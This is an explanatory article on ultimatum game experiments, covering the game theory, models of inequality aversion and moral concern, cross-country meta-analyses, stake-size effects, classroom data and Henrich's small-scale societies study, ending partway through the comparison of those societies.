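# Ultimatum game offers and rejections across cultures, and how group interaction changes them

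## What is the ultimatum game, and what do offers and rejections show?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment with two people. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, called the stake. The responder, who knows the size of the stake, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. They cannot negotiate, and there is no second round. The offer is the responder's proposed share, and all offers below are percentages of the stake.

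The ultimatum game attracts interest largely because rejecting an offer costs the responder money. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2, and much of the literature is a debate over what they get in return.

The economist Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum game experiment with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze on a grant of 1,000 German marks, and they published it in 1982. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) recall that earlier bargaining experiments usually let people talk face to face, so looks, charm or prior acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted the simplest bargaining situation he could find, without those influences.

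### The prediction for two people who want only money

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction: they work out the last move first, then ask what the earlier mover will do in view of it. Take a stake of ten $1 coins and two players who each want as much money as possible and know this about each other. The responder moves last and compares the offer with zero, so one coin is enough. The proposer foresees this, offers one coin and keeps nine. (A responder who gets an offer of nothing is indifferent, so there is also an equilibrium in which the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts. If the stake is infinitely divisible, it is the only one.)

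This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing plans alone, and any split can meet that weaker condition. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything under five coins and the proposer offers five, neither can gain by changing plans. But a responder who wanted only money would abandon that plan and accept if offered four coins.

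Equal offers are weaker evidence than rejections against the theory that players are selfish. A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused may well offer half, but a selfish responder has no reason to refuse anything above zero.

### What students do

Most of the data come from university students. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that students' most common offer is almost always 50%, their mean offer is between 40 and 45%, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, by Fehr and Schmidt, pooled 875 offers from experiments in seven countries. About 71% of the offers were between 40 and 50%, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Offers varied somewhat by country, but proposers did not generally offer the minimum in any of the seven.

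Near-equal offers can remain common even when the stake is large. In Indonesia, students divided 200,000 rupiahs, about three months' income for them, and 57% of their offers were between 40 and 50% of the sum. But when experimenters in India raised the sum to as much as 40 weeks' wages, rejection rates approached zero. It seems that responders do consider how much money they would give up by refusing, but that the amount has to be very large before nearly all of them accept.

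Confusion doesn't seem to be a good explanation either. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which people played 100 rounds, each with a randomly chosen stranger. Proposers quickly settled on offering half and responders on demanding half, which is the opposite of learning to play the selfish equilibrium.

The equal split depends on how the players get the money. In most experiments the money is a windfall, and neither player has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, players paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Proposers then typically offered about a third of the money, and hardly anyone split it equally. So 50% is what people think proper when nobody has earned the money.

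### What each measure can reveal

An offer of 50% could come from generosity or from fear of rejection. The dictator game separates these motives by removing the right to reject, so the other person must accept whatever the proposer offers. Students' most common offer then drops to 0%, and their mean offer is usually between 20 and 30%. The difference between the mean offers in the two games suggests that fear of rejection accounts for roughly 10 to 25 percentage points of the average ultimatum offer.

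That subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Güth and Kocher object that responders in the dictator game can neither express a view on the offer nor veto it, and so must accept gifts they might have refused. They prefer to compare the ultimatum game with the impunity game, where the responder can still refuse but the proposer keeps his or her share regardless.

Most experiments are also one-shot and anonymous, meaning the two players interact only once and never learn who the other was. A responder therefore can't build a reputation for toughness, and a proposer need not fear revenge. This removes the most obvious selfish reasons for rejecting a low offer. But the experimenters can usually see who did what, and proposers may be generous partly because they want to look decent in front of them.

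Experiments also differ in how they record the responder's decision. Under direct response, the responder sees one actual offer and accepts or rejects it. Low offers are rare, so an experiment may produce almost no information about how people respond to them. Under the strategy method, responders state in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. A shorter version asks only for the minimum acceptable offer, on the assumption that anyone who accepts 30%, for example, also accepts everything above it. Most people do, but a few refuse offers of more than half, and the shorter version does not record those refusals.

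The two procedures may not give the same results. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons across many games and found no difference in 16. Where they did find a pattern, people punished more under direct response, perhaps because a real insult stings more than an imagined one. Oxoby and McLeish (2004), in *Sequential decision and strategy vector methods in ultimatum bargaining*, saw little difference. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method*, gathered 63 ultimatum experiments from 31 papers and found acceptance rates 20 percentage points higher under direct response, which points the other way. Those experiments also differed in other ways, so the size of the procedure's effect is uncertain. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat rejection rates from the two procedures as directly comparable.

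### The offer that earns the most

To tell whether proposers are generous, it helps to know what a selfish proposer would offer real responders, who sometimes reject offers. If x is the offer as a fraction of the stake and p(x) is the chance that the responder accepts it, the proposer's expected earnings are (1 − x) × p(x), since a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. The income-maximising offer is the x that makes this product largest.

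Suppose that responders accept half of all 20% offers, 95% of 40% offers and every 50% offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's share if accepted | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 95% | 60% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A selfish proposer choosing among these three offers would pick 40%. The invented figures are close to real ones. Güth and Kocher report that the most profitable offer in actual experiments is either around 40% or the equal split. Students' average offer of 40 to 45% could therefore reflect almost no generosity.

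An offer above the income-maximising one doesn't prove kindness either. Henrich and colleagues point out that a proposer who dislikes risk may pay for certainty, and one who doesn't know how often people reject may add a safety margin. In the example, raising the offer from 40% to 50% removes a 5% risk of rejection but gives up another 10% of the stake. If the proposer values an amount of money m at m to the power r, where r = 1 means indifference to risk, the safer offer is better only if r is below about 0.28. That is strong caution, so ordinary risk aversion probably wouldn't explain the higher offer here, though ignorance of the rejection rate might.

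### A model of disliking inequality

The best-known formal account of rejection is the one that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. They kept the assumption that people calculate well and dropped the assumption that everyone cares only about his or her own money. For two players, a person's utility is

U = own money − a × max(other's money − own money, 0) − b × max(own money − other's money, 0)

The parameter a is the weight on being behind, and b is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than a, which means people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

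The responder's behaviour follows in a few lines. With an offer x below one half, the responder would get x, the proposer would get 1 − x, and the gap between them would be 1 − 2x. Accepting gives utility x − a(1 − 2x). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, so there is no gap and utility is zero. The responder accepts when

x − a(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, which rearranges to x ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

A responder with a = 0 accepts any offer. The threshold is 25% when a = 0.5 and 33% when a = 1, and it stays below 50% however large a becomes. The responder always accepts offers of 50% or more, because losing the whole stake would outweigh the benefit of removing an advantage over the proposer. The model therefore can't explain people who reject offers of more than half.

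A proposer with b above 0.5 prefers sharing to keeping and offers 50% even without the threat of rejection, while one with b below 0.5 offers the least the responder will accept. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) reports Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, in which 30% of people have an a of 0, 30% an a of 0.5, 30% an a of 1 and 10% an a of 4. The lowest offers these groups accept are 0, 25, 33 and 44%, respectively. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which earns an expected 60% of the stake, compared with 45% from offering 25% and 56% from offering 44%. The many 50% offers must therefore come from the 40% of people to whom the calibration assigns b = 0.6.

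Fehr and Schmidt chose those numbers to match earlier ultimatum experiments, so the fit is not independent evidence for the model. Nunnari and Pozzi combined estimates of the parameters from 40 articles. Their weighted average is 0.467 for a, which corresponds to a threshold of about 24%, and 0.331 for b. But around 40% of the individual estimates of a are zero or negative. Estimates also tend to be higher in strategic games than in tasks where one person decides alone. If a measured only a dislike of unequal outcomes, it shouldn't much matter whether another player helped cause them. In the ultimatum game, the parameter may well partly reflect anger at the proposer.

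### Rival explanations of rejection

Few researchers still argue that most people are purely self-interested. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review laboratory and field evidence and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. Researchers disagree about which of these preferences lead people to reject offers.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model focuses on intentions. People want to be kind to those who treat them kindly and to hurt those who mean them harm, so an unequal split provokes rejection only if it looks deliberate. An experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch, summarised by Güth and Kocher, gives this some support. Proposers could choose not to know what the responder would get, and responders accepted almost every offer. The outcomes could be just as unequal, but they were harder to read as an insult. Grimm and Mengel found that making responders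 wait before answering lowered the rejection of unfair offers. This suggests that some rejections come from anger that fades, since a settled distaste for inequality should survive a wait.

A moral account holds that responders follow a personal rule about what is right. It has often travelled with the idea that rejection is a public-spirited act by generous people who enforce a fairness norm, a shared expectation about which splits are proper. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, argue against this. Their model keeps the weight a on being behind, which they call spite, and adds a weight k on a Kantian question: what would I earn if everyone acted as I do? If money counts one for one and the responder's own offers are no lower than the threshold, the threshold becomes

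a/(1 − k + 2a).

With k = 0, this is the Fehr–Schmidt formula. With a = 0.5, raising k to 0.25 raises the threshold from 25% to about 29%. With a = 0, the threshold is zero for any k below 1, so moral concern in this model can increase rejection but can't cause it on its own.

They then used choices that 96 people had made in an earlier experiment to estimate types. One type, 29% of the sample, would give away nearly 40% as dictators and reject some positive offers. Another, 38%, would give nothing as dictators and also reject some positive offers. The remaining third would accept any offer. This fits earlier findings that both generous and stingy dictators can be keen to punish, and it makes rejection a poor measure of generosity. The numerical estimates are weak, since the average predicted threshold was about 3% of the stake, compared with 33% in one earlier experiment with actual responders.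 Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative. Their result about spite also depends on how they define morality, because a responder who follows the rule "never agree to an unfair deal" would reject low offers without spite.

### Rejection that hurts only the responder

The impunity game is one way to look for such a rule. The proposer keeps 1 − x whether or not the responder refuses, and in the private version never learns of the refusal, so refusing can't punish anyone or send a message. It doesn't reduce inequality either. For an offer x below one half, an inequality-averse responder gets x − a(1 − 2x) from accepting and −a(1 − x) from refusing, so accepting is better by x(1 + a). Spite, retaliation and dislike of inequality therefore all imply that responders should accept every positive offer.

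*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) reports two online studies in which a total of 2,572 American participants divided ten cents or ten pence. Each person played either the ultimatum game or the impunity game, in both roles, and stated a minimum acceptable offer. In the second study, half the participants also read the instruction "please decide according to what you think is morally right".

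| | Ultimatum game | Impunity game |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: mean offer | 48.2% | 38.1% |
| Study 1: mean minimum acceptable offer | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| Study 2: mean offer, no instruction | 47.9% | 43.2% |
| Study 2: mean offer, moral instruction | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Study 2: mean minimum acceptable offer, no instruction | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Study 2: mean minimum acceptable offer, moral instruction | 39.7% | 42.3% |

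In the impunity game, where a rejection takes money only from the responder, people given no moral instruction were willing to reject offers of up to about a third of the stake. The moral instruction raised both offers and demands in that game but had no significant effect on either in the ultimatum game. Ultimatum offers may have had little room to rise, which would partly explain the result, since 81% of proposers already gave half without the instruction. This can't explain the lack of effect on responders, because their average demand was well below half.

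The first study measured moral attitudes with a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and similar matters. People with higher scores tended to make higher offers only in the impunity game, but they tended to set higher minimum acceptable offers in both games. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite the correlation with minimum acceptable offers in support of their amplifier. The second study fits their account less well, because an appeal to morality should have raised demands in the ultimatum game too, and spite doesn't explain refusals in the impunity game.

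It's plausible, then, that some responders do follow a rule or protect their self-respect. But it's unclear how many would do so if more money were at stake, because with only ten cents to lose, they could demand a high share on principle at almost no cost. In the first study, 49% of ultimatum responders demanded exactly half, so at least that many would have rejected a 40% offer, which responders in ordinary experiments almost always accept. Given these stated demands, a selfish proposer would have done better by offering 50% than 40%, so even the generous-looking offers in the table need no moral explanation.

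### Three meanings of group interaction

In all of these experiments, two people each decide alone and know nothing about each other. Researchers who bring groups into the game have changed this setup in different ways that are easy to confuse.

In a joint group decision, several people agree on one offer or one response, so the outcome depends on how they combine their views. For example, three responders might have minimum acceptable offers of 0, 25 and 33% and face an offer of 30%. If they vote honestly, they accept it under majority rule but reject it if acceptance must be unanimous.

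A responder may instead decide alone but share a nationality, a village or a team with the proposer. The responder then has no one to persuade, but the shared membership might change how much he or she minds getting less than the proposer, or how he or she interprets a low offer.

In another kind of interaction, the responder talks with other people, takes their advice or sees what they chose, and then decides privately. The proposer may be a stranger. Any effect has to come through what the responder has learned or felt, such as a new idea of which offers other people refuse. A discussion that ends in separate, private answers is also this kind of interaction, because the people in it never have to agree.

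## Do people in industrialised countries play it differently?

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, were the first to try to measure differences in bargaining between countries. In each city, they ran an ultimatum game, which people played for ten rounds with a new partner each time, and a market experiment in which several people competed to trade.

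The market served as a control, because instructions in Hebrew, Slovene, English and Japanese can never match exactly, and neither can the currencies or the experimenters. If one of these differences distorted behaviour in Tokyo, it should have distorted the Tokyo market too. But trading converged to the equilibrium in all four cities, with no differences that affected what people earned. Bargaining, however, differed between cities and never reached the selfish equilibrium in any of them. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel.

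The market experiment is a useful but incomplete control. A trader who wants a fair price in a competitive market can't impose one, because somebody else will trade on other terms. A translation that made people think harder about fairness could therefore change how they bargain without changing the market results.

### Lower offers without more refusals

Israelis might have offered less because they bargain harder, in which case responders in Jerusalem should also have been harder to satisfy and more deals should have failed there. But lower offers would also make more deals fail even if responders were the same everywhere. Suppose that in each of two cities, 10% of responders refuse an offer of 40% and nobody refuses half. If everyone in the first city offers 40% and everyone in the second offers half, the rejection rate will be 10% in the first and zero in the second.

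Roth and colleagues found that rejections were not more frequent where offers were lower, so responders in the cities with lower offers must have accepted offers that responders elsewhere would have refused. This suggests that the cities differed in what people considered an acceptable offer, and that proposers and responders in the same city largely agreed about it. They presented this as a conjecture that other experiments would have to confirm.

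The evidence is stronger for responders than for proposers. The lower offers in Jerusalem could come from a shared fairness norm, or from selfish proposers learning over several rounds that local responders accept less.

In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner later fitted a model to the same data. Each player's utility is a weighted sum of both players' money, plus some uncertainty about payoffs. They found that responders in all four countries on average put a negative weight on the proposer's earnings, meaning they would give up some of their own money to reduce them. Ignoring the uncertainty, a responder with weight w accepts a share x when x + w(1 − x) is at least zero, so the lowest acceptable offer is −w/(1 − w). A weight of −0.25 gives a threshold of 20%, and a weight of −0.5 gives 33%. On this reading, responders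 in all four countries are willing to punish, and any difference between countries is in how strongly.

### One city per country

Two smaller comparisons from 1999 show that such rankings can be unstable. Buchan, Croson and Johnson recruited similar groups of students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found that the Americans offered less, whereas Roth and colleagues had found the opposite for Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Okada and Riedl studied ultimatum games with coalition formation in Vienna and Kyoto and found no difference in offers or rejections.

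Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, use the conflicting findings on Japan and the United States to raise a general objection. These studies usually take one city from each country, so they can't show whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. If cities within a country differ as much as cities in different countries, it makes little sense to call the result a national or cultural difference. The experiments also don't identify which feature of a culture should matter.

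A meta-analysis pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. It included only the standard game between two individuals, played for real money, and treated each experiment in each location as one data point. The mean offer was 40% of the money, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Across experiments, mean offers ranged from 26 to 58%, and rejection rates from 0 to 40%.

The table gives the averages that Oosterbeek and colleagues report for industrialised countries with at least two results, plus the single result from Yugoslavia.

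| Place | Results | Mean offer | Share of all offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern US | 22 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| Western US | 6 | 42.6% | 9.4% |
| Israel | 5 | 41.7% | 17.7% |
| Japan | 3 | 44.7% | 19.3% |
| France | 3 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Slovakia | 3 | 43.2% | 12.7% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 42.3% | 9.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 34.3% | 23.4% |
| Romania | 2 | 37.0% | 23.5% |
| Yugoslavia | 1 | 44.3% | 26.7% |

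These are raw averages from experiments that differ in many ways, but they don't reproduce the 1991 ranking. Israeli proposers offered about as much as Americans, and Japanese proposers offered more than either. The low offers in Jerusalem may well have been specific to that group of students.

### Responders differed between regions, proposers did not

Most countries had too few results to analyse separately, so Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the countries into eight regions. They compared the regions while holding constant the size of the stake, the year, the use of the strategy method, the players' experience and whether they studied economics.

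No region's offers differed significantly from those in the eastern United States. The estimated gaps ranged from about zero for Western Europe to 3.9 percentage points for Africa. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest differences. For Western Europe, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.8 points below the eastern United States to 3.6 points above it.

Rejection rates did differ for offers of the same size. Responders in Asia rejected about 13 percentage points more often than those in the eastern United States, and responders in the western United States about 7 points less often. The gap within the United States is significant at the 5% level, but the gap between Asia and the eastern United States is significant only at the 10% level.

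The Asian result is also weak evidence about Japan, because the group combines Japan with Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, whose average rejection rates run from 5% in Mongolia to 33.5% in Papua New Guinea. Japan's own average is only about two points above that of the eastern United States. The clearest regional difference in the analysis is therefore between the eastern and western United States, which is hard to explain by national culture.

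How experimenters recorded the decision mattered about as much as geography. Rejection rates were almost 13 percentage points higher in studies that used the strategy method than in studies where responders answered an actual offer. Chen and Schonger found a gap in the same direction in their collection of ultimatum experiments.

### Respect for authority

Oosterbeek and colleagues added national scores from other research to find out which cultural traits might matter. They took scores for individualism and "power distance" (how far people expect and accept that power is unequal) from Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees. To measure respect for authority, they used a scale from traditional to secular values from Ronald Inglehart's work on the World Values Survey. They also tried trust, belief in competition, income per head and income inequality.

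Respect for authority was the only measure related to offers. Proposers offered about 1.6 percentage points less for each additional point on the scale. Japan scores −1.58 and the United States 1.11, so the estimate implies that Japanese proposers should offer about 4 percentage points more than American ones. That agrees with the comparison of Pennsylvania and Tokyo but disagrees with the results of Roth and colleagues.

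Oosterbeek and colleagues had predicted this link, reasoning that people who respect authority would offer less as proposers and refuse less as responders. But after controlling for the size of the offer, they found that responders in high-scoring countries were not significantly less likely to refuse, so any proposers who counted on deference were apparently mistaken.

The result looks weak for other reasons too. They had scores for only 13 of the 25 countries and filled in the average for the rest. They also tested seven national measures against both offers and rejections, and 14 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.7 false positives on average by chance. Peru has both the highest score for respect for authority and the lowest mean offer, 26%, but that offer came from 21 Machiguenga men in the Amazon, whose values a national survey may describe poorly.

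### Could the size of the stake explain it?

Ten dollars is worth more to a student in a poorer country than to one in a richer country. If people behave differently when more money is at stake, some apparent differences between countries could be due to what the money was worth.

Experiments on offers give this explanation little support. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) collects experiments that varied the stake and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Across thirteen ultimatum game comparisons, the average effect was d = 0.02, so offers with small and large stakes differed by 2% of a standard deviation. If individual offers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a difference of 0.2 points, and even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.14) would be only 1.4 points.

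In the median experiment, the larger stake was ten times the smaller one, and the median large stake was $100. The effect did not grow noticeably in experiments with a wider gap between the stakes. In dictator games, by contrast, larger stakes reduced giving slightly (d = 0.14). One plausible reason is that ultimatum proposers also have more to lose from a refusal when the stakes are larger, though the evidence that the two games differ in this way is weak.

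The Indian experiment mentioned earlier had the widest range of stakes, with the largest a thousand times the smallest. Proposers there offered smaller shares when the stake was larger. Larney and colleagues put the effect at 0.27, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.62. Very large stakes may therefore lower the share offered somewhat, but experiments in industrialised countries rarely use stakes that large.

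Stake size may explain rejections better than it explains offers. In the Indian experiment, rejections almost disappeared at the highest stake. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that the rejection rate fell as stakes rose, by about one percentage point for each additional 1% of annual income per head. Across the full range of stakes in their data, from almost nothing to 17.6% of annual income per head, rejections fall by about 18 points, while offers fall by less than 6.

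Differences between rich countries cover only a tiny part of that range. By their income figures, $10 was about 0.06% of income per head in the United States and 0.10% in Israel. Their estimate implies that this gap would change the rejection rate by about 0.05 percentage points. A straight line may understate the effect at small stakes, but it would have to do so more than a hundredfold to explain the 7-point gap between the eastern and western United States.

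Their estimates also show that responders care about more than the amount they would receive. Raising the stake by 48%, from 0.65% to 0.96% of income per head, reduced rejections by as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. If only the amount mattered, the larger stake should have reduced rejections more, because it gives the responder far more extra money.

### Similar offers may have different motives

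Proposers in two countries can make the same average offer for different reasons, such as generosity or fear of rejection. In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two motives by comparing ultimatum with dictator games across countries at different levels of economic development. They combined 96 ultimatum results from 29 countries with 144 dictator results from 30 countries. To keep the two games comparable, they left out experiments with hypothetical money, earned roles, named partners or stakes below $4.

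They measured development in three ways: a combined measure of income per head, human development and poverty; the share of people with a bank account; and the World Bank's ranking of how easy it is to do business. The table shows the offers that the model in their 2017 draft predicted for the least and most developed countries in the sample.

| Measure of development | Level | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer |
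|---|---|---|---|
| Income, human development and poverty | Lowest | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| | Highest | 38.3% | 20.6% |
| Bank accounts | Lowest | 42.1% | 39.3% |
| | Highest | 39.4% | 24.4% |
| Ease of doing business | Lowest | 40.3% | 37.8% |
| | Highest | 40.1% | 23.4% |

Ultimatum offers hardly change with development, but dictator offers fall steeply. The gap between them is about 3 to 6 percentage points at the lowest level of development and 15 to 18 points at the highest. If this gap reflects fear of rejection, as is usually assumed, that fear accounts for well over a third of the average ultimatum offer in the richest countries and much less in the poorest.

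Part of that pattern comes from who took part and where. Experimenters in rich countries mostly test students in laboratories, while those in poor countries more often test other adults in the field. When Cochard and colleagues allowed for this, dictator offers were about 6 points lower in laboratory experiments and ultimatum offers about 3 points higher, which widens the gap by about 9 points independently of national income. Dictator offers still fell with development, but only about half as steeply by the combined measure, and ultimatum offers no longer varied significantly with development.

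Cochard and colleagues conclude that people in less developed countries tend to be fair and people in more developed countries tend to be unfair, which goes further than the evidence. They call a dictator fair if he or she gives at least as much as an ultimatum proposer would, and they assume that ultimatum proposers offer the average of responders' minimum acceptable offers. But about half of responders would refuse that offer if their minimums were spread evenly around the average, so a proposer maximising income would usually offer more. The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers can also be small because responders in a given place seldom refuse, so proposers have little to fear from making a low offer. The 6-point gap on the combined measure is not statistically significant, but that does not show that there is no gap.

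### Ten thousand classroom games

Between 2013 and 2017, instructors ran about 2,000 classroom experiments in bargaining and trade on MobLab, an online teaching platform. Because the platform gave every class nearly the same screens and rules, differences between countries are less likely to come from differences in procedure. The ultimatum games produced 10,507 pairs of offers and responses. About half came from one-shot games, and the rest from games in which the same two students played each other repeatedly.

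The sample is large, but four American regions supplied 74% of the observations, while Japan supplied 209 and China 137. Most students played without money at stake, though some earned course credit. A check of 58 sessions found similar behaviour under different incentives, but too few classes used real money to show what effect it would have.

Across the ten countries and regions, chance can't account for 87% of the observed spread in offers. For acceptance, after allowing for the size of the offer, this share was 31%, and no place differed significantly from the others. The share, called I², is (Q − 9)/Q, where Q is the sum of the squared distances between each place's average and the overall average, weighted by precision. If the places were truly identical, Q would be about 9, one less than the number of places. It was about 67 for offers and 13 for acceptance.

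With big samples, I² can be high even when the differences are small. The average offer was about 35%. Students in Canada and in the southern and western United States offered 36 to 37%, and students in Spain offered 25 to 30%. However, all the Spanish observations came from game theory classes, where students offered over 5 percentage points less than those in introductory economics. Without the game theory classes, I² for offers falls to 57%, with a confidence interval from 10 to 80%.

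These results seem to reverse those of Oosterbeek and colleagues, who found differences among responders but not proposers. The two can be partly reconciled, because a gap of 2 or 3 points is detectable with thousands of offers but would disappear among 75 experiments with different procedures. The finding on acceptance is also uncertain. The confidence interval for its I² runs from 0 to 67%, so real differences among responders remain possible.

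The classroom data also include a much larger version of the market control. In the opening trading period of the platform's most common market set-up, I² was 27% for the first price and 18% for the last. As in 1991, students in different countries traded similarly but bargained somewhat differently.

The evidence only modestly supports the conjecture about local norms. If it is right, responders should accept a given offer more readily in places where offers are lower. The rank correlation between average offers and acceptance was in the predicted direction, at −0.53, but with only ten places, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

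In every country, acceptance jumped at exactly 50%, by about 16 percentage points in one-shot games. Students also answered equal offers faster, in 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for an offer of 49%. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, an offer of 50% is barely more equal than one of 49%, so the rejection rate should barely change. The jump makes more sense if people treat an equal split as a separate category. Students in all these countries apparently do so, and if they differ, it is over how far below half an offer may fall.

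### How much variation is left

Knowing the region where an experiment took place doesn't help to predict average offers. The characteristics of the experiments explained 14% of the variation across the 75 results, and adding seven variables for region raised this to 21%. But any seven extra variables would raise the figure somewhat. After the standard correction for this, adding the regions lowers the explained share from 8% to about 6%. For rejection rates, the regions do improve prediction to a limited extent, raising the corrected share from 27% to 35%.

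Much of the remaining variation in rejection rates is probably noise. The average experiment had about 32 pairs. If the true rejection rate were 16% everywhere, experiments of that size would still produce rates with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 10.7, so chance could produce over a third of the variance. A country with two or three such experiments can easily show an unusually high or low rejection rate by chance, and the 22-point gap between France and the Netherlands in the table is based on five results.

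Differences in offers are harder to dismiss as noise, because an average of 32 offers varies less by chance. But in the industrialised countries with at least two results, average offers range only from 34 to 45%, a narrower range than in small-scale societies. A difference of a few points between two countries could reflect a fairness norm, but in the classroom games, taking a course in game theory can be associated with a difference just as large.

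## How far do offers and rejections vary across small-scale societies?

By the mid-1990s, students in Taiwan, Israel, Japan, Slovenia, Java and the United States had all played the ultimatum game in roughly the same way. Boyd and Henrich, in *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, wrote that many economists had come to believe this behaviour came from innate reasoning that all humans share. But these students all lived in large societies where people use money and deal with strangers every day, so their similarity is weak evidence about people who live differently.

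As a graduate student in anthropology, Joseph Henrich heard about the game in Robert Boyd's seminar and took it to Camisea, a Machiguenga village in the Peruvian Amazon. Families there grow food in forest gardens and depend little on anyone outside the household. Ensminger and Henrich recall in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume* that Henrich and Boyd both expected the Machiguenga to play like everyone else.

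Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, described ultimatum game bargaining among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, and a later comparative paper by Henrich and colleagues gives the figures. The average offer among 21 pairs was 26% of the stake. The most common offer was 15%, followed by 25%, and 72% of proposers chose one of the two. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30%, yet responders refused only one. Students, by contrast, refuse about half of 20% offers.

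Henrich worried that he had made a mistake in the procedure, so he repeated it with graduate students in Los Angeles. To match what the money was worth in Camisea, he gave each pair $160. All but one of the students split it equally, and the average offer was 48%. The students knew Henrich personally, as the Machiguenga did, so familiarity with the experimenter probably doesn't explain the low offers in Peru. But the Machiguenga may still have understood the instructions differently.

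### Fifteen societies

This left open whether something odd had happened in one village or people in such societies really do bargain differently (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004, *Overview and Synthesis*). To find out, twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in twelve countries. They chose some societies that resembled the Machiguenga and others that differed widely from one another, so the sample shows how far behaviour can vary but isn't representative of small-scale societies in general.

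In total, 564 pairs played one-shot, anonymous games for a stake worth at least a day's local wages. In most places, responders accepted or rejected an actual offer. The table gives the results for eight of the societies.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (gardeners, Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15%, then 25% | 1 of 21 (5%) | 1 of 10 |
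| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20%, then 50% | 13 of 55 (24%) | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (gardeners, Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50%, then 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 6 |
| Au (foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 (27%) | 1 of 1 |
| Orma (herders, Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 (4%) | no such offers |
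| Ache (gardeners and foragers, Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera (whale hunters, Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (20%)* | 3 of 8* |

*Responses to offers that the researcher invented.

The Quichua of Ecuador had the lowest average offer in the project, at 25%, and Lamalera had the highest, at 57%. That range is about three times as wide as the range among industrialised countries with more than one experiment.

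The Lamalera and Ache rows need some care. In Lamalera, the players divided packs of cigarettes, because the researcher didn't want the game to look like gambling. He also showed responders invented offers of between 10 and 50%, with an average of 30%. The rejection rate there therefore indicates how people treat low offers, but not how often they rejected real ones. For the Ache, the published figures conflict. Henrich and colleagues list 40% as the most common offer, made by 22% of proposers, but they also write that 79% offered either 40% or half. If no offer was made by more than 22% of proposers, any two offers can account for at most 44% of them. The average offer of 48% and the absence of rejections don't depend on which figure is right.

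### Low offers do not always go with tolerant responders

Among the Machiguenga, the Quichua and the Tsimane, proposers often made low offers and responders accepted them. Quichua responders accepted all 14 offers they received, although 57% of these were for 30% or less. Tsimane offers were higher on average, but 47% were for 30% or less, and responders rejected none.

Hadza proposers made low offers too, and responders rejected nine of the 21 offers of 20% or less. This fits how the Hadza share food. They share meat widely but complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to bring it in unseen. People who don't share face gossip and may be shunned. Proposers in the game may have been trying to get away with keeping more, and responders may have been punishing them for it, as people in camp do.

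Ache and Orma proposers offered close to half, and responders refused almost nothing. The Ache also share meat, but successful hunters avoid boasting and often leave their catch outside camp for others to find. The Ache and the Hadza both live by foraging, yet they play the game differently. These comparisons between play and daily life are plausible, but the researchers made most of them after seeing the results, and almost any society has customs that resemble generous play and others that resemble selfish play.

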